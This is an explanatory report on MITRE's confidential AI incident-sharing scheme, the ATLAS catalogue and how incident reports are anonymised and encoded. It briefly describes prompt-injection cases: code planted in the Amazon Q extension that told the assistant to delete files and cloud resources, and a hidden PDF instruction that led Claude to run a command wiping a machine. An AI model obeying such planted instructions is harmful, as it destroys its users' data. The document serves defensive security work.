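# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing Initiative: Confidential Reporting of Attacks on AI Systems

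## What the initiative is and why MITRE started it

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative is a confidential scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them. An organisation that has had such an incident reports it through a form on a public website. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, stores the report, removes the details that would identify the sender and shares the rest with a community of organisations it trusts. The website opened in September 2024, and MITRE (2024) announced it on 2 October.

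The value of a scheme like this depends mainly on the reports it receives, which outsiders cannot see. This raises the questions of whether members contribute, how the scheme compares with public incident databases (open collections of AI failures that editors build mostly from news reports), and what it has produced since 2024 for its members or anyone else.

### The Center, ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE runs federally funded research centres and works with government and industry. It says it has worked on cybersecurity for more than fifty years (MITRE, 2024). It already keeps industry-wide records through the CVE list of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities and a database for sharing aviation safety data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) presents the AI scheme as a counterpart to both.

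MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (the Center), a privately funded, non-profit research centre, built the scheme. Its members are organisations outside government with strong security teams, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. They pay for joint projects and lend experts to them. The Center normally publishes its results free for everyone, but it shares the incident reports only with the trusted community, and only in anonymised form.

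Security teams know MITRE best for ATT&CK, a free catalogue of how attackers behave, which MITRE compiles from observations of real attacks. ATT&CK is useful because it gives analysts at different organisations, such as a bank and the FBI, the same name for the same manoeuvre. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who lead ATLAS and the Center respectively, point out that the FBI and other US agencies use ATT&CK's terms in their public warnings.

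MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version of ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in 2020. It covers attacks on AI and is modelled on ATT&CK. It lists tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are ways of pursuing them. For example, exfiltration, the theft of data, is a tactic, and one technique for it is getting an AI agent to send the data out with its own tools. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025.

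MITRE accepts different evidence for the two catalogues. ATLAS also includes demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack a system to test it, so much of it describes what attackers could do and has no known victim. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Evidence for "Realized" is the hardest to get, and a confidential report of a real attack could supply it.

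### Incidents, near misses and exercises

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single case. Amazon Q is Amazon's AI assistant, which programmers can add as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes an attack on that extension in July 2025. On 13 July someone used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension's repository. The code would have started the assistant on the user's machine with instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Four days later, Amazon shipped the code to users in an ordinary release. It acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running.

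The over-broad token was a *vulnerability*, a weakness that exists whether or not anyone uses it. The insertion of the code was an *incident*, and MITRE labels it as one. It was also what safety engineers call a *near miss*, an event that could have done harm but did none, in this case because the attacker made a mistake, though MITRE's entry does not use that label. The entry is a *case study*, a public write-up that breaks an attack down into techniques. If Amazon had filed a confidential incident report with MITRE, that separate document could have included details missing from the case study, and only the trusted community would have seen the anonymised version.

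If a red team had planted the same code to test whether Amazon's reviewers would catch it, MITRE would have called that an *exercise*. ATLAS includes a real exercise with a similar payload. The security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF file, and when a user asked Anthropic's Claude to work with the file, Claude ran a command to delete everything on the machine. HiddenLayer was showing that the attack was possible, and nobody lost any data to an attacker.

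Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a policy paper of May 2024, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential danger. The Amazon Q case caused no harm, so it looks like a hazard under those definitions. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides from a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, use a broader definition from a government cybersecurity playbook, which counts any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under that definition, the Amazon Q case was an incident as soon as the code was in the extension. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the threshold as a design decision. It compares reporting schemes along seven dimensions, one of which is how far a risk must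 have materialised before an event belongs in the system. Anyone comparing MITRE's numbers with those of a public database therefore has to check first whether both count the same kind of event.

### From informal sharing to a website

Members of the ATLAS community were sharing incidents well before there was a form for it. According to MITRE's announcement, they had been doing so for two years, which puts the start in about autumn 2022. By November 2023 the community had an anonymised dataset of attacks and vulnerabilities, and MITRE (2023) said the next stage of the work would focus on expanding it. A MITRE fact sheet from the same month describes one submitted incident, an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that cost the authority more than $77 million (MITRE, 2023). According to Liaghati and Baker, two people in China bought photographs on the black market, turned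 them into crude videos of moving faces, and used a modified phone to feed these to the system in place of the camera picture. They then used the accounts they gained to send false invoices.

*Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) reports that the Center formalised the work further on 11 June 2024 with the Secure AI project. Mechanisms for sharing incidents were the first of the project's four aims. The others were new case studies, new mitigations (defences) and keeping ATLAS consistent with ATT&CK. Sundar also asked for organisations willing to contribute incident data, before the Center had a website where they could do so.

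The first version of the site went up three months later. In their slides presenting the release, Liaghati and Baker invited organisations to beta-test the submission system and showed a mock-up of a trends dashboard, labelled "notional".

A second phase of Secure AI followed in May 2025. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) again names four aims: to "expedite" incident sharing, expand ATLAS, produce vulnerability reports that others can reproduce, and write playbooks for test attacks. During this phase MITRE also investigated OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers and that acts without constant supervision. MITRE uses the word "incident" more loosely in its blog posts than in its data. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the subject of that work as incidents, but the four OpenClaw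 case studies that MITRE had added to ATLAS three days earlier are all labeled "exercise", and all four cite material that the researchers had put on the open internet.

The phase ended with the ATLAS updates of April 2026. The closing account, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), lists new techniques and case studies, a monthly release schedule, a first "rapid response" report and easier ways for outsiders to propose additions to ATLAS. It does not mention confidential incident sharing, which had been one of the four aims a year earlier, but the omission may mean little because the account is about ATLAS. Secure AI itself continues as a standing project.

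### The problem as MITRE put it

Three weeks after the launch, Christina Liaghati told the trade publication IT Brew that MITRE had seen a growing need for real-world data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild" (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). The goal was to give the community data from "outside of an organization's single view", so that its members could decide which risks to deal with first as they put more AI into use.

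Liaghati does not spell out the underlying difficulty, which is that a company sees only the attacks it notices on its own systems. It cannot tell from these whether an attack is rare or is affecting half its industry that month, so it cannot sensibly decide which defences to prioritise. ShadowRay, one of the case studies the Center released with the website, shows how long such a situation can last. Ray is a software framework for running AI workloads across many machines, and one of its interfaces let anyone who could reach it start jobs without authorisation. Security scans did not flag this because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Colter and colleagues write that unknown attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing data and using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. Nobody can know whether pooled reports would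 have shortened those seven months, but it is plausible that several victims with odd computing bills would have learned something from one another.

Pooled reports can warn organisations about attacks and show which attacks are common, but MITRE's statements don't separate these two uses. A single good report is enough for a warning if it arrives quickly, and MITRE uses the word "rapid" in nearly everything it has written about the scheme. Liaghati's remark about priorities depends on knowing which attacks are common, which takes many reports from organisations similar to those reading them. Even many voluntary reports only count the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to send in, and they don't show how many systems were exposed. A scheme with a handful of contributors could still provide useful warnings, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to worry more about poisoned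 training data or hidden instructions in documents.

MITRE expected organisations to be reluctant to report incidents. Liaghati told IT Brew that reports were anonymous so that organisations would not fear for their reputation, and that the form had few required fields to make reporting easier. Less than a month before the launch, a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would have NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the national vulnerability database and study the need for voluntary incident reporting. Liaghati welcomed the bill and saw room for several such efforts.

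### Which events the scheme is for

The announcement invites reports of "attacks or accidents that involved AI-enabled systems". MITRE means something narrower than this wording, which could also cover a burglary planned with a chatbot. Liaghati and Baker distinguish three ways in which AI and cybersecurity meet: securing AI systems against attack, using AI to defend networks, and attackers using AI as a tool. They place the project in the first category.

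In their slides, Raunak and Cihon describe AI as the object in an attack on AI and as the subject in misuse and malfunction, where harm comes about through the AI. MITRE's initiative covers attacks and malfunctions but not misuse, in which the system may work properly and the problem is the person using it.

In November 2023 MITRE said that the ATLAS community's sharing had already expanded beyond security to fairness, interpretability, reliability, robustness, safety and privacy. On paper, this means a lender can report that its model wrongly turns down one group of applicants, even though this is an accident and not an attack. But ATLAS defines every tactic as something an adversary is trying to do, so its vocabulary for comparing attacks is of little use for accidents, which have no adversary.

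The distinction between attacks on AI and attacks that use AI has become less clear in MITRE's knowledge bases since 2024. Sundar's plan of May 2025 extended ATLAS to "the malicious use of AI in cyber". One ATLAS case study covers LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and linked to a Russian state-backed group. The malware prompts a language model to write commands for the infected computer, but the model itself was not attacked. Another case study describes a backdoor that used an OpenAI programming interface as a hidden channel for receiving orders. MITRE lists the interface as the target, although the attackers were spying on the organisation whose computers were infected. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them breach Mexican government infrastructure.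 For incident sharing, however, Sundar's plan kept the older scope of attacks on AI systems and failures in them.

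## How a report is submitted, anonymised and passed on

MITRE described how a report moves through the system in a blog post, an announcement and a set of slides, all from the last four months of 2024. The submission form was already online, but the charts of trends were only an idea. It is less clear whether the steps in between, from storing a report to releasing it to receivers (the organisations in the trusted community), were in use, because MITRE described what the system could do but gave no example of a report that had been through it.

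### From the form to the database

According to MITRE's announcement, anyone can submit a report through the public site, whether or not they belong to the Center or helped build the scheme. The form was still online in July 2025 and had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws.

The first submitters used a system that MITRE was still testing. When Liaghati and Baker called for beta testers in December 2024, they asked for successful red-team exercises as well as incidents. This makes sense for a new scheme, because a company can describe an attack by its own testers without admitting that a criminal got in. But recipients who want to know what attackers are doing need MITRE to distinguish exercises from real incidents, as it does in the public case studies.

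Submitters share their incidents under a data sharing agreement, according to the slides. Such agreements normally set out what the recipient may do with the data, who else may see it and how long the recipient may keep it. The terms of this one are not in the slides or the announcement. It is also unclear whether each organisation signs a contract or accepts standard conditions on the website. A large company's lawyers can take weeks to review a contract, so a company that hasn't signed one in advance might be too late to warn others about an attack in progress.

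The report then goes into what Liaghati and Baker call a protected database. They don't explain how MITRE protects it or which staff can open it. A list of weaknesses at named companies would be useful to an attacker, especially if some of the companies hadn't fixed them yet. Longpre and colleagues see this danger in any central store of AI flaws, so they designed their own reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to keep no copies of reports. The reporter creates a report and decides where to send it. MITRE can't easily do the same, because it has to hold reports in one place to find patterns across organisations.

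### Anonymising and releasing a report

Liaghati described the reports to IT Brew as anonymised, but according to the slides the data "can be anonymized" for sharing. This wording may describe only what the system can do, or it may allow some reports to be passed on in fuller form, for instance with the submitter's consent. Colter and colleagues wrote of "appropriately sanitized and technically focused" data, which suggests that receivers would learn how an attack worked but little about the victim.

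None of these accounts explains who edits the reports, what rules they follow, or whether the submitter can check the edited version before MITRE releases it. Such a check would be an easy safeguard, since the submitter knows best which details would reveal its identity. But it would take time, and MITRE wants reports to be shared rapidly.

According to the October announcement, trusted contributors "receive" anonymised data. But in December, Liaghati and Baker asked organisations what information they would want for dealing with incidents, so MITRE was apparently still deciding what a release should contain. One security team might want a short alert within hours, while another might prefer a full reconstruction of the attack a month later, which would require much more from the submitter.

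The dashboards were further from being ready. MITRE wanted to combine the reports and chart them so that members could analyse risks across many organisations, but the slides contain only the "notional" mock-up. The plan Sundar published in May 2025 still listed distributing anonymised information as an aim and did not mention a dashboard.

### Who may receive the reports

Under the rule in the announcement, MITRE considers an organisation for membership of the trusted community once someone there has submitted an incident. This gives organisations some reason to report but doesn't guarantee them a place. IT Brew described organisations as reporting "in exchange for membership", which wrongly makes admission sound automatic.

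It's unclear whether an independent researcher who submits an incident can join, since they have no organisation for MITRE to consider. The announcement also doesn't say whether an organisation can join without reporting anything. A small company that has noticed no attacks on its AI systems would have nothing to submit, though it may need the warnings most. Nor does the announcement say whether the 16 collaborators it names became receivers automatically. Colter and colleagues describe members as contributors who both receive and share data, so MITRE seems to have expected members to report. The paper doesn't say how often, or whether a member that stopped reporting would lose access.

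MITRE gave no criteria for admission in the announcement, the blog post or the slides. It has good reason to keep some discretion, because otherwise an attacker could invent an incident to read everyone else's. But a prospective submitter can't tell from these documents who will see its report, how long MITRE keeps the original, or whether a recipient may forward the anonymised version to a supplier or customer.

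The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* names Marsh Risk as the Center's first member from insurance and risk management. Membership of the Center is separate from membership of the trusted community, and the report does not suggest that Marsh receives incident data. But before reporting an attack it failed to stop, a company that buys cyber insurance would want to know whether insurers and brokers can receive that data.

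Government access is just as unclear. Colter and colleagues wanted the scheme to be a "safe space" where industry, government and a wider community could share incidents, so public bodies may be among the intended receivers. MITRE already runs the CVE list on behalf of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to the slides, the people behind ATLAS were also involved in a NATO task group whose purposes included sharing threat intelligence and vulnerabilities. These links don't establish that an agency can open the incident database. Still, a bank's lawyers would ask whether its regulator could be a receiver, and MITRE doesn't answer that in its descriptions of the scheme.

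### Anonymity and legal confidentiality

MITRE publicly offered to keep submitters anonymous to the other members. This may be less than a submitter assumes "anonymous" means. A submitter may also want to hide its identity from MITRE, or want assurance that nobody can use the report against it in law.

Submitters do not seem to be anonymous to MITRE itself. Longpre and colleagues checked whether 12 reporting systems allowed people to report without disclosing who they were. Three did: Anthropic's form for reporting vulnerabilities, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle vulnerabilities. MITRE's form was not among them. The admission rule also suggests this, since MITRE has to know which organisation it is considering for membership.

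If MITRE knows who sent a report, it can ask questions and check that the incident happened. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts about their own tool, they heard that anonymity encourages people who fear retaliation to report, but makes their reports harder to verify and follow up. They decided to make contact details optional and encourage people to give them. MITRE has more reason to insist on a name than a public suggestion box does, because it sends warnings to banks and hospitals, and a false report could waste a lot of work. The drawback is that submitters have to trust MITRE with a record of who was attacked, and an employee who wants to report something their employer is hiding gets little protection.

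When MITRE passes a report on, it protects the victim's identity by editing the report and limiting who can read it. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, MITRE and CISA were the only operators with a process for sharing reports with others but no route to making them public. Limiting the readership keeps a report away from journalists and most attackers. But the intended readers are security specialists, often in the victim's industry, who are better able than the public to work out who the victim was.

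Editing a report to anonymise it doesn't make the original legally confidential. Suppose an attack on a hospital operator's AI system exposes patient records, and a patient sues. The patient's lawyers might try to obtain the original report as evidence that the operator knew of the weakness. The data sharing agreement could forbid MITRE to hand the report over voluntarily, but a private contract doesn't normally override a court order. If the operator also has a contract with the system's supplier that restricts what it can disclose about the product, reporting the attack could cause a dispute.

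These problems go beyond MITRE. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, names antitrust law, liability and contracts as barriers to sharing, and suggests safe harbours (legal protection for organisations that share in good faith). It also lists anonymisation and access control for incident reports as still needing research, nearly two years after MITRE opened its site. MITRE's announcement doesn't mention a safe harbour for submitters.

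### An illustration of re-identification

Even a short description of a submitter can be enough to identify it. Suppose MITRE replaces a submitter's name with "a bank", and the receiver knows or guesses that the report came from one of the 16 collaborators MITRE named in October 2024. Three of them are banks: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered. If the report says "a hospital operator" instead, the only candidate is HCA Healthcare.

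An organisation that receives a report may also be one of the possible submitters, in which case it can rule itself out. If there are three candidates and Citigroup is one of them, Citigroup knows that it didn't send the report, so only two banks are left. If the report also gives the bank's headquarters as London, only Standard Chartered fits. A wrong guess also does harm, because members may come to suspect a bank that had no incident.

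MITRE could protect the submitter by leaving out the sector, which would bring the number of candidates back to 16 but could make the report less useful. Suppose the attackers hid instructions in referral letters that an AI system summarised for doctors. Another hospital operator would want to know that the victim was a hospital, because it probably receives similar letters and may use a similar system. If MITRE leaves out "hospital operator" but keeps the referral letters, readers can still guess the sector. If it changes the letters to "documents", the report becomes a general warning about hidden instructions, which most security teams have heard before.

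A broader label is a compromise. The table shows how many candidates each label leaves among the 16 collaborators of 2024 and among the 16 participants that Cunningham and Dotter listed in May 2026.

| Description of the submitter | Candidates in 2024 | Candidates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital operator | 1 | 1 |
| A bank | 3 | 5 |
| A bank, hospital operator or telecoms company | 5 | 7 |
| No sector given | 16 | 16 |

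A participant's anonymity depends less on the total number of participants than on how many fit the description in a report. Banks became somewhat harder to identify between the two lists, because Lloyds Banking Group and National Australia Bank appear on the later one. HCA Healthcare did not, because the later list adds no other hospital operator. A scheme that wants to protect hospitals therefore has to recruit more hospitals. Another security company would help only in reports that give no sector.

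A dashboard chart could identify HCA as easily as the report if it showed one incident in health care and HCA were the only hospital operator taking part. MITRE could withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, three organisations, but health care would then not appear on the dashboard until at least two more organisations from the sector had reported incidents.

Anyone can submit a report, so the pool of possible reporters extends beyond these lists. Liaghati and Baker put the number of organisations involved with ATLAS at more than 150. But a receiver trying to identify a victim would focus on the organisations likely to report. If members believe that only a handful do, each of those is easier to identify, and the rest have more reason to stay silent. A bank might be harder to identify if it reported through FS-ISAC, the body through which financial firms exchange threat information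 and one of the 2024 collaborators. Receivers would then have to guess among all FS-ISAC members, although MITRE's announcement doesn't describe such a route.

The technical content can also reveal who submitted a report. Colter and colleagues wrote that information about the affected system and its users, the attacker and how the victim detected the incident can be vital for improving defences. An informed reader could recognise these details. Microsoft, which sells AI services, and CrowdStrike, which investigates break-ins for clients, both worked on the project. If either had dealt with the same incident as a supplier or an investigator, it might recognise the report even with no sector given.

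### Invitations to contribute

MITRE and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense have continued to ask for reports. The Center's *2025 Impact Report* invites organisations to take part in the incident sharing platform and calls Secure AI, with 17 members, the Center's largest project ever. Its page of headline figures gives the numbers of researchers, countries, organisations and finished projects, but not of incident reports. The Center's project page, *Secure AI*, also asks for "data contributors" but doesn't give their number.

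Documents like these show what MITRE designed and that it still wanted the scheme to work more than a year after the launch, but they are poor evidence of its use. The 17 members paid for or worked on a research project that also covered ATLAS and test attacks, and any of them could have done so without filing a report. MITRE would keep inviting reports whether it had received hundreds or none, so the continuing invitations don't show how much the scheme has been used.

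## What the form asks and how an incident is encoded

MITRE can compare reports from different organisations only if the reports describe the same things in the same terms. Colter and colleagues name four kinds of information worth sharing: the affected AI artefacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. An artefact is anything that goes into building or running a model, such as training data, a model file or a software library.

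Suppose an insurer's chatbot leaks customer records. The artefact might be a model the insurer downloaded from a public website, the system is the chatbot, and the users are the customers. Another company running the same model would want to know about the artefact first. A company with a different model but the same monitoring software might care more about detection, because the insurer may have learned of the leak from a customer's complaint rather than from the software.

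### How STIX links the parts of a report

MITRE based its format on version 2.1 of STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard that lets security programs exchange threat information. A STIX file, or *bundle*, holds objects, each with its own type and identifier. An *incident* object represents the event, an *attack pattern* a method of attack, a *vulnerability* a weakness, and a *course of action* a defence. *Relationship* objects link pairs of other objects, for example to record that a course of action mitigates a vulnerability.

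Separate objects make reports easier to compare. If ten companies report the same method, ten incidents link to one attack pattern, and a program can count the links. MITRE has also published the ATLAS matrix as a STIX bundle, according to Colter and colleagues, so its techniques already exist as objects that reports can link to. A technique's identifier is safer to cite than its wording, because the wording changes. *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* is a machine-readable copy of the techniques from CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident response centre. Its entry for AML.T0000.002 still uses the term "machine learning system", while MITRE's current text under the same number uses "AI system".

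STIX doesn't fit MITRE's purpose perfectly. As dogesec's *ATLAS STIX based framework for AI* explains, it has no object for a tactic, so MITRE uses its own type. The incident object is a bigger problem, because in version 2.1 it is little more than a placeholder with a name and a description. To store the answers to a long form, MITRE has to add its own fields or spread the answers over other objects.

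### ShadowRay as a bundle

The ShadowRay attacks on the Ray framework are a good test because the public record is detailed and MITRE has encoded them itself. Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks, published the original account, *ShadowRay*. The simplified bundle below shows how one of the techniques connects to the incident, the weakness and a defence. It uses short labels in place of the random identifiers in real STIX files and leaves out dates and other technical fields. It illustrates the STIX standard, and MITRE's own format may arrange the information differently.

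```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "objects": [
    {"type": "incident", "id": "incident--1", "name": "ShadowRay"},
    {"type": "vulnerability", "id": "vulnerability--1",
     "name": "CVE-2023-48022"},
    {"type": "attack-pattern", "id": "attack-pattern--2",
     "name": "Exploit Public-Facing Application",
     "external_id": "AML.T0049"},
    {"type": "course-of-action", "id": "course-of-action--1",
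     "name": "Block internet access to the Ray dashboard"},

    {"type": "relationship", "source_ref": "incident--1",
     "relationship_type": "related-to",
     "target_ref": "attack-pattern--2"},
    {"type": "relationship", "source_ref": "attack-pattern--2",
     "relationship_type": "targets",
     "target_ref": "vulnerability--1"},
    {"type": "relationship", "source_ref": "course-of-action--1",
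     "relationship_type": "mitigates",
     "target_ref": "vulnerability--1"}
  ]
}
```

The first four objects are the things described, and the last three link them. The link from the incident to the technique is the vague "related-to" because STIX 2.1 doesn't define a more specific one for incidents.

PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, shows no defence connected to AML.T0049, so the defence comes from Ray's documentation, which tells users to run the software only inside a protected network. The vulnerability also needs to be chosen carefully, because PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay* connects five CVE numbers to the case, and Ray's developer, Anyscale, fixed four of those flaws in version 2.8.1. Oligo Security saw attackers exploiting the fifth, which Anyscale regards as a feature.

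To complete the bundle, an analyst would add the other six techniques in the same way, each with a link to the incident. The complete bundle would contain 19 objects, nine of which are links. The table lists all seven techniques in the order of ATLAS case study AML.CS0023. The identifiers match MITRE's July 2026 release of the data. The last column gives the evidence from Oligo Security's account.

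| Step | Tactic | ATLAS technique | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | AML.T0006, Active Scanning | Inferred, since a scan would find the exposed dashboards |
| 2 | Initial Access | AML.T0049, Exploit Public-Facing Application | Attackers' commands in the job histories |
| 3 | Collection | AML.T0035, AI Artifact Collection | Models and data within the attackers' reach |
| 4 | Credential Access | AML.T0055, Unsecured Credentials | Stolen password hashes; exposed keys and tokens |
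| 5 | Exfiltration | AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Connections that let attackers run commands remotely |
| 6 | Initial Access | AML.T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | A possibility that the exposed tokens created |
| 7 | Impact | AML.T0048.000, External Harms: Financial Harm | Cryptocurrency miners on the machines |

### What the encoding keeps and loses

The bundle keeps what a program needs to match this incident with others. A company that uses Ray can search for the CVE number, and an analyst can find every other report that involves AML.T0049. The bundle could also use *indicator* objects to list the internet addresses that Oligo Security published for the attackers' servers and mining pools. These might be the most useful part of an urgent warning, because a security team can search its logs for them the same day.

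For this case, the ATLAS data does not distinguish what attackers did from what they could have done. It links the case to all seven techniques with the same word, "employs". But in step 6, MITRE writes only that exposed tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, "could allow" an attacker to replace a victim's models, and Oligo Security also describes this as a possibility. Anyone who counts those links to learn what attackers do in practice will count a model replacement that nobody reported.

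The bundle also drops the order of the steps, although ATLAS records which step leads to which. STIX allows a start time on a link, but a victim often can't date each step. Even the start of the ShadowRay attacks is uncertain. Oligo Security traced the first miner to 21 February 2024, but the address it connected to had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, before researchers disclosed the flaw.

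There is also no obvious place to record the dispute over whether the reported flaw was really a flaw. An analyst could explain it in a free-text description, but a program that compares reports would probably miss it. The dispute still matters to anyone choosing a defence. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0*, which covers a later wave of attacks, reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the company's first discovery. This suggests that many users did not follow the advice in the documentation, though an exposed server has not necessarily been breached.

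A financial figure can be misread when it is separated from its explanation, as happened with these attacks. Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost $1 billion, and noted that a single machine could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent. Colter and colleagues presented the estimate as a cost to users, and the slides by Liaghati and Baker give a financial impact of more than $1 billion, although Oligo's figure did not measure victims' losses. If a submitter enters only the amount in a field for financial harm, receivers can't tell whether it means the value of the resources that might have been compromised or the losses to victims.

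MITRE has also encoded the attacks in ATT&CK. That entry, *ShadowRay* (2024), treats them as a campaign that lasted from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists ten techniques. Only one, exploiting a public-facing application, corresponds to a technique in the ATLAS version. The ATT&CK entry covers details such as disguised code and the theft of computing power, while the ATLAS entry covers the danger to models and training data. Both draw on the same research, but a receiver who saw only the two lists might take them for two different attacks.

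### An accident with no attacker

The scheme also invites reports of accidents, which are harder to encode. For example, a hospital might have an AI system that its developer trained to recognise one disease. A doctor who doesn't know this might use it on a patient with another disease and get a wrong result that delays treatment.

The incident object works as before, and the hospital can describe what happened in words. The attack pattern is a problem because ATLAS tactics all assume an adversary. A hospital looking for the nearest match might choose AML.T0048.003, the entry for harm to users, but its mistake would then appear in the data as an attack.

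The hospital could leave out the attack pattern and enter the gap in the training data as a vulnerability. That label fits poorly, since a vulnerability in STIX is a weakness that someone can exploit, and nobody exploited this one. The hospital could also add a course of action, such as a warning when a doctor uses the system for a disease it doesn't cover. An accurate encoding would contain an incident, a course of action and a long description. Analysts could find it with a text search, but it would be missing from any chart of techniques.

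MITRE's form may handle accidents better than ATLAS does. According to Longpre and colleagues, the form sorts incidents by their impact on the system and the harm they cause, and both categories apply whether or not there was an attacker. Recipients of the reports could then see, for example, how often AI systems delay medical treatment. They would still need shared terms for the causes of accidents to know which to prevent first.

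### How MITRE's form compares with others

Longpre and colleagues based the comparison behind FLARE-AI on 12 of the field's most discussed reporting systems, which came from AI developers, incident databases, security organisations such as MITRE and a few others. The OECD's system was a reporting framework that did not yet have a form the public could submit.

They recorded which events each system accepted, how it classified them, how many fields it had and what happened to a report afterwards. They also checked each form against a list of about 30 kinds of information, such as the date, the affected system, the severity and the steps to reproduce the problem. A form received credit only for information it explicitly requested or collected automatically. The table is ordered by total length. A range means the number of fields depended on earlier answers.

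| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| Anthropic, vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
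| Google, AI vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| AIAAIC, a public incident repository | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI, vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Of the 12 reporting systems compared, MITRE's had the longest form, and only CISA's required more fields. Nine of the systems required nine fields or fewer. MITRE's form also did not allow anonymous reports, and it offered no way to publish reports.

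These results are hard to reconcile with Liaghati's remark to IT Brew in October 2024 that the form deliberately had few required fields. Fifteen is a lot compared with other forms, though she may have meant that most fields were optional, as 38 of the 53 were. MITRE may also have added required fields after the interview, since it was asking testers for feedback. According to the appendix, Longpre and colleagues examined the version that was online on 20 July 2025, nine months after she spoke. The comparison doesn't include the 2024 version, so it doesn't show whether MITRE added any.

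The number of fields is also a rough measure of effort, because choosing a country from a menu takes a second, while explaining how an attacker got into a system can take days of investigation. Longpre and colleagues did not time people filling in MITRE's form or measure how many gave up. But the OECD framework covered more kinds of information with 29 fields than MITRE's form did with 53. MITRE may have wanted finer detail on each subject, or it may be able to shorten the form without losing much.

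MITRE's form did not ask whether the reporter had already made the problem public or planned to. Only the forms of Google and the CERT Coordination Center did. MITRE has a particular reason to ask, because recipients could identify the victim by matching an anonymised report with a news story.

### A reporter's effort and a recipient's needs

A longer form makes each report more useful but brings in fewer reports. Among the people Longpre and colleagues consulted, reporters wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more detail. For example, if someone reports a fault in "Claude", Anthropic's developers may be unable to reproduce it without knowing which version it was, which mode it was running in, and whether the person used the website or another company's product.

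The right length for the form depends on how MITRE wants to use the reports. A warning might need only the affected software, the method of attack and a few technical traces. To find trends, MITRE needs the same fields filled in across many reports, and optional fields are a weak basis for this. If large banks complete all 53 fields and small companies stop at 15, the detailed statistics will mostly describe large banks.

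MITRE could ask different questions about different types of incident, which would get more detail without burdening everyone. The *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023), a model format for governments from the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology, starts with general questions for every incident, then adds a second layer that depends on the type of incident and a third with technical detail. MITRE's form apparently didn't adapt in this way in July 2025, since Longpre and colleagues give a single number of fields for it rather than a range, so the hospital in the example above would presumably have seen the questions about the attacker.

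FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even possessing such material can be a crime. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. The tool has at most 30 fields, six of them required, yet it covers 22 kinds of information, more than any of the 12 systems. Its creators chose which kinds to count, so its high total is not surprising. The tool could easily record the hospital's accident as harm caused without bad intentions.

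The larger change would be in how reports are sent after the form is filled in. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models now has to fill in a separate form for each company, and often another for a public database. With FLARE-AI, the researcher writes one report and chooses recipients from a list of dozens, and the tool sends it to them in a machine-readable format. MITRE worked with Longpre and colleagues on the tool. If MITRE accepted such reports for the initiative, it could hear from people who would not have used its own form.

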